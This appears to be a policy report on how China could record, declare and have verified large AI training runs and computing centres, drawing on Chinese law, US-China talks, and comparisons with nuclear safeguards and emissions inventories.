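A run needs its own identifier because computing centres record jobs, and one run can consist of many jobs. Developers restart training after faults, move it between clusters and fine-tune the result later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload with its user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. One sample entry records 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200. At 2.5 PFLOPS per chip and 40% of peak, that is about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would fill about 29 such entries. An official could add them up if they shared a run identifier. MIIT's existing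 identifiers can't be used for this because they identify the chips for sale, not the job.

The duty on own-use clusters should fall on whoever controls the chips, since a landlord may know only how much electricity they draw. The limit should apply to a company's total across all its sites, because a developer could otherwise stay below it by dividing its chips among several buildings. A company with 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 29 days. A limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would therefore cover nearly everyone able to reach 10^24 FLOP within a month, while leaving out most university laboratories.

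The joining office could find unreported runs by comparing notices with each centre's load. Suppose a centre with 10,000 H100s was 90% busy for 60 days, using about 13 million chip-hours. If the only notice from that site covers 10^25 FLOP, the run explains about 7 million of them at 40% of peak. The office would then ask how the other 6 million were used. Baker and colleagues base their whole scheme on this kind of accounting, in which declared uses must add up to everything a cluster did. They also suggest that cloud providers and host governments should report violations on their own computers or territory. A Chinese centre that had to repeat the run identifier would find it harder to claim that it knew nothing about a customer's training.

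MIIT is the most practical place for the office, because it already receives the register, the monitoring data and the energy-inspection tables. The office would still need the Cyberspace Administration's filings to connect a run to a released model, and the data administration's load readings to check the total. Companies' social credit codes could link most of these files. The Statistics Law would bar the office from obtaining the data administration's yearly company return.

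A ministry can issue a notice quickly, and computing centres are used to receiving them. But under China's Legislation Law, even a formal ministry rule cannot add to companies' duties without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. MIIT would run little legal risk by adding fields to reports that centres already submit. Its legal basis would be weaker if it ordered a developer with no customers to describe each training run. Regulators might argue that the Cybersecurity Law gives them a sufficient basis, as they did for the 2023 measures on generative AI. Even then, a ministry rule could impose only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, which would do little to deter a company that spends billions of yuan on chips.

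Requiring approval before training would take more than a ministry notice, because the approval would amount to a licence and the Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create new licences on their own. The MIRI draft goes further and would let American inspectors inside Chinese data centres refuse permission for a Chinese company's run. No Chinese ministry could grant foreign officials that power by itself.

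## Whether Beijing would report and whether others could check

Chinese officials collected many of their computing records under promises or orders of secrecy. In its census notice of April 2025, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatisation forbade companies to leak or sell census data to any organisation or person, and said it would deal severely with violations. But the notice did not limit which government bodies could have the data or what the central government could do with it.

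### How the secrecy rules treat different records

The Statistics Law, amended in September 2024, also limits what officials can share. Nobody may give outsiders survey data that identifies a single respondent or would let them infer who it was, and officials who do so face disciplinary action. Agencies must, however, publish survey totals promptly unless another rule makes them confidential. In a small place, even a total can reveal a respondent's data. One centre manages most of Xiamen's public computing capacity, so the city's total is close to that centre's own figure.

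The census may fall outside the Statistics Law. Under that law, every statistical form must carry an approval or filing number and an expiry date, and respondents may refuse a form that lacks them. Shanghai's commission cited an order from three central agencies as its authority and did not mention the law. If the law doesn't apply, the government faces fewer restrictions on the census than on the National Data Administration's yearly company return, which the law clearly covers.

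The State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, protects information whose disclosure could harm China's security or interests, including economic and technological matters. The law does not mention computing centres, but the secrecy administration and the ministries decide what is secret in each field. They need to publish those decisions only within the relevant circles, so a foreign government might not know whether a register of computing centres was secret until it asked to see one. Officials must also protect data that become secret only when combined, so a national list with chip counts could be a state secret even though Shanghai openly named 111 computing facilities in its 2026 energy inspections.

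A further category, "work secrets", covers information that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that the duty to protect work secrets falls mainly on government staff. An official could therefore refuse a foreign request for an ordinary spreadsheet without classifying it as a state secret.

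| Record | Treatment now | What sending it abroad would take |
|---|---|---|
| National and provincial totals | Agencies publish them | No new permission |
| Names of sites | Shanghai publishes some | A decision that the combined list is not secret, or an approved transfer |
| Chip counts for each site | Confidential | The same, with protection for trade secrets |
| Company returns under the Statistics Law | For statistics only | A change in the law, or a new request to the company on another legal basis |
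| Contracts and job logs | Held by companies and some city offices | An order or the company's consent, and possibly a data-export review |

None of this stops the central government from reporting if it is determined to. The State Secrets Law lets agencies give secrets to foreign bodies under separate national rules, and formal publication can declassify a document. The law also covers secrets that China has promised a foreign party it will keep. Chinese officials could use that clause to protect American declarations they received in exchange for their own.

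### What China has said and done about international oversight

Xi Jinping set out China's general position in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative. It calls on countries that supply AI abroad to respect their customers' "national sovereignty", and it opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which in Beijing's view include American export controls. It also calls on developers to build AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but it places no matching duty on governments to open their records to one another.

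Chinese diplomats usually discuss computing power as something poorer countries need more of. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for more computing infrastructure around the world and unified standards for computing power. Such standards could one day make national declarations comparable, though the plan's purpose is wider access.

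The same priorities shaped the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States is not a founding member.

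WAICO's three announced tasks are training and technical help for developing countries, matching countries' resources with one another's needs, and support for the UN's role in AI governance. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that the organisation works on the principle of sovereign equality and will not place "unnecessary" limits on any member's AI development. The tasks do not include inspecting members or collecting reports on their computing centres. WAICO could add a voluntary register later, but without the United States it could not offer China the information China would most want in return.

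China also works through the UN, where it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024. The following year the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on non-military AI and has no power to demand national data.

### The talks with the United States

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the NDRC, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration took part as supporting agencies. The officials who hold most of the relevant records have therefore been involved in such talks before. Later that year Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel lapsed after the change of government in Washington,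 according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to revive the talks. Quartz reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political discussions, which would suit work on units and reporting forms. In September, Xi told Trump that they could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical.

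By 11 November, the United States and China planned to share methods for testing models and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notifications each side would give. Officials would use such a channel after something had gone wrong, whereas a notice of a training run would describe work that was going to plan.

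In a Reuters report on the November summit in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding on military AI but did not mention computing records (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far, China has accepted talks, general principles and an emergency channel. It has not publicly offered to declare its computing centres or training runs, and there is no public sign that Washington has offered to declare its own.

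### Reasons to report and reasons to refuse

Beijing's best reason to report would be to receive notice of American runs in return. Today a Chinese official who wanted to know when an American laboratory was starting a very large run would have to rely on company announcements or spies.

Reporting could also give China more say over how an agreement counts computing power. For example, a rule that rated every chip at its peak speed would overstate the computing power of clusters of domestic chips with weaker software, so Chinese negotiators would want to count the operations the chips actually performed.

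A limit on the largest runs might also restrain American companies more than Chinese ones. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips. If he is right, American developers would reach a high limit sooner, and Beijing would give up little by accepting it. Chinese leaders would lose interest in such a limit if they expected to catch up quickly.

Some Chinese experts put more weight on shared danger. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. The center's deputy director argues for practical cooperation alongside competition (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). A government could accept these arguments for keeping in contact without agreeing to declare any chips.

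Chip shortages give Beijing a strong reason to refuse to report. A register listing the chip models at each site would show which companies still depended on Nvidia and how quickly Huawei was replacing it. Bessent says China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because China is building up its own suppliers. American officials could use the register to check whether he is right and to work out which export controls were hurting China most.

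Sanctions make the problem worse. If the register included serial numbers, as Scher and colleagues propose, an American investigator could compare them with sales records to find smuggled chips. A report on a run in Norway or Malaysia could also help Washington enforce its new limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas computing. Beijing would probably demand immunity for declared chips, which Washington would find hard to grant.

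Companies have secrets to protect too. A competitor that knew the start date and size of ByteDance's next run could estimate when the model would appear and how capable it might be. A full list of sites would also be valuable intelligence in a conflict.

These risks are greatest for the site register, the report China could most easily compile. A notice giving only a run's developer, start date and rough size would expose much less about chips, so a confidential notice of this kind, covering only the largest runs, seems the more likely first offer. Chinese agencies have poor records of these details, however, and officials would have to start collecting them.

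### What China declares about nuclear material

China has turned domestic records into international declarations before. In 1988 it signed a safeguards agreement, which took effect in 1989, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China did not have to accept inspections, but it offered a list of civilian facilities from which the agency could choose sites to inspect.

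At a chosen facility, the operator measures its uranium or plutonium and keeps accounts. The Chinese authorities send the agency reports based on those accounts, and inspectors check them against the material itself. The basic calculation is

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of material, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 1,050 left. If inspectors measure 1,049, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and they have to judge whether measurement error explains it. Inspectors also use seals and cameras between visits, so the operator cannot easily move material and later change the records to match.

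The weakness of nuclear safeguards in China is that the International Atomic Energy Agency has applied them at only a handful of sites, including a power reactor at Qinshan, a small research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi. China decides which facilities to offer for inspection, and the arrangement excludes its weapons programme. The inspections can show that the declared material is where China says it is, but they were never meant to show how much material the whole country has.

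Under guidelines that nine countries adopted in the late 1990s, China declared its stock of separated civilian plutonium every year. The arrangement included no independent verification. China reported about 41 kilograms for the end of 2016, then stopped reporting for years while it built reactors and reprocessing plants that made the figure more important. Because the declarations were voluntary, other governments could complain but could not penalise China. If China declared AI training runs on the same terms, it could stop just as easily once the declarations began to reveal something important.

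Inspectors could account for chips much as they account for uranium, by counting them, reading their serial numbers and asking where missing ones went. They cannot check a training run this way, because it uses computing time and leaves no material to measure. After 10,000 chips have trained a model for two months, they look the same as if they had been answering questions. The model itself is stored data, which its owner can copy without reducing the original. Inspectors therefore need logs to check a run.

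### Greenhouse gases and the missing coal

China's climate reports cover far more of the economy. China submitted its first national greenhouse-gas inventory to the UN climate secretariat in 2004, for emissions in 1994. Officials cannot meter every chimney, so they estimate most carbon dioxide emissions from energy statistics. For coal, they multiply the tonnes burned by the carbon in each tonne and the share of that carbon that burns. The calculation is much like estimating FLOP from chip-hours and the chips' average speed.

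China's official coal figures were badly wrong. After a national economic census found coal use that earlier surveys had missed, much of it by smaller companies, the statistics bureau revised its data back to 2000. Its 2015 yearbook put 2012 consumption at 4.12 billion tonnes, 17% above the original figure of about 3.53 billion. The difference equalled more than 70% of American coal consumption in 2012. Foreign journalists and energy analysts noticed the change shortly before the Paris climate summit.

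International reviewers had not found the error. The UN did not formally review China's inventories until after China submitted a new kind of report, covering 2012 emissions, in January 2017. Experts then examined that report and other countries asked questions. Under the Paris Agreement, reviews must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. Reviewers can point out a gap in a country's method, but they can't visit a factory to check its coal receipts.

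Outsiders had seen signs of problems in the domestic records, however. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Guan, Liu and colleagues calculated China's 2010 emissions from national statistics and again from provincial ones, and the totals differed by 1.4 billion tonnes. At least one total had to be wrong, though not necessarily deliberately. The later revision corrected the series, and China also recalculated an earlier inventory, so publishing detailed statistics did eventually improve the emissions figures China declared.

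That process took years, a delay that would matter more for AI than it does for the climate. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a corrected total for 2012 was still useful in 2015. If a government learned of a dangerous training run three years late, the model would already have been in use for a long time. An annual total would not reveal a single run of 10^26 FLOP either, because a 17% error in national computing capacity is several times larger than such a run.

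Climate scientists can also get independent evidence by measuring the air. In 2018 and 2019, researchers used monitoring stations, including ones in South Korea and Japan, to trace new emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 to eastern China. The Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Training a language model releases nothing that would let a foreign monitoring station identify it.

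### Testing a declaration from outside

Foreign analysts would therefore have to combine several indirect checks, some of which need no Chinese cooperation.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A site exists, its rough size, and its cooling and power equipment | The chip model, the tenant or the purpose |
| Power use | The most chips a site could be running, and whether its load is steady | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users |
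| Chip sales | How many chips suppliers delivered to known buyers | Smuggled chips, or where delivered chips are now |
| Site visits | The chips present that day, their serial numbers and how they connect | What they did last month, or whether other sites exist |
| Sampling of records | Whether selected entries match logs, bills and meters | Jobs that nobody entered in the records |

Suppose China declared 20,000 H100s at one site. The chips, the rest of the servers and the cooling would draw about 31 megawatts. If satellite images showed a substation and cooling equipment for 100 megawatts, the site could support about 64,000. The extra capacity might be unused, or it might be used by ordinary servers. A thermal image could show whether the cooling was running. But only the grid company or the site's own meter could give an accurate reading of electricity use, so images are most useful for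 deciding which site to ask about.

Chip sales provide a check on the national total. Nvidia and the American government have records of licensed sales, and analysts can estimate Huawei's output from supplies of its components. Both figures would need adjusting for smuggled, stored, broken and exported chips. Even an honest declaration might not match them at first, because CAICT's total for servers shipped by 2023 was nearly twice its total for working facilities. Until China reconciled its counts, inspectors could not tell whether missing chips were in a secret cluster or a warehouse of old servers.

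Visits can settle the type and number of chips at a site, and random sampling keeps the work manageable. If 5% of the entries in a long equipment list are false, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a chance of

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

of finding at least one. The same calculation applies to job records, provided the inspector can recognise a false entry by comparing it with the original logs. But an inspector can only sample what is on the list. If the government leaves out an entire centre, checking every declared chip would not find it, so inspectors would also need the right to visit sites that images or sales records had made them suspect.

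The Chinese government could refuse such visits and still allow useful checks. A company could show inspectors selected invoices, meter readings and log files at a neutral office, with the customers' names covered. The inspectors could check whether the records agreed with one another, but they would have to trust that the records came from the declared machines.

### Can the government simply edit the records?

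The Chinese government controls the registers, the state grid company and many of the landlords, so if it wanted to hide a run, it could change the figures before reporting them. Kang Yi, then head of the statistics bureau, told legislators in April 2024 that some localities and departments still faked statistics and that the penalties were too light. The amended Statistics Law forbids officials to alter survey data. That rule may restrain a mayor who wants better numbers, but it offers foreigners little protection if China's leaders decide to falsify the figures.

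A false record would have to agree with many others. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 48,000 H100s for 60 days would use about 91 million kilowatt-hours before cooling. To hide the whole cluster, officials would have to remove it from the register and the monitoring platform, then alter the electricity accounts, the energy inspection records and perhaps the landlord's published revenue. They could not alter Nvidia's sales records or a foreign company's satellite images. Each change would also involve people who might make a mistake or talk.

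This reply is persuasive for large sites that already appear in several records. It is weaker for a military centre that civilian agencies never recorded, because officials would have no records to alter. Ordinary errors also make a false report somewhat harder to detect. The two official national totals still differ by several times the capacity of a cluster this size, so a missing one would not stand out.

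A government could also report its chips and electricity use accurately but claim that they were used to answer users' questions rather than to train a model. The equipment list, electricity bill and satellite image would still match the report. To challenge the claim, inspectors would need job logs, network readings or evidence of whether real customers were using the system, and the company that did the training holds most of those records.
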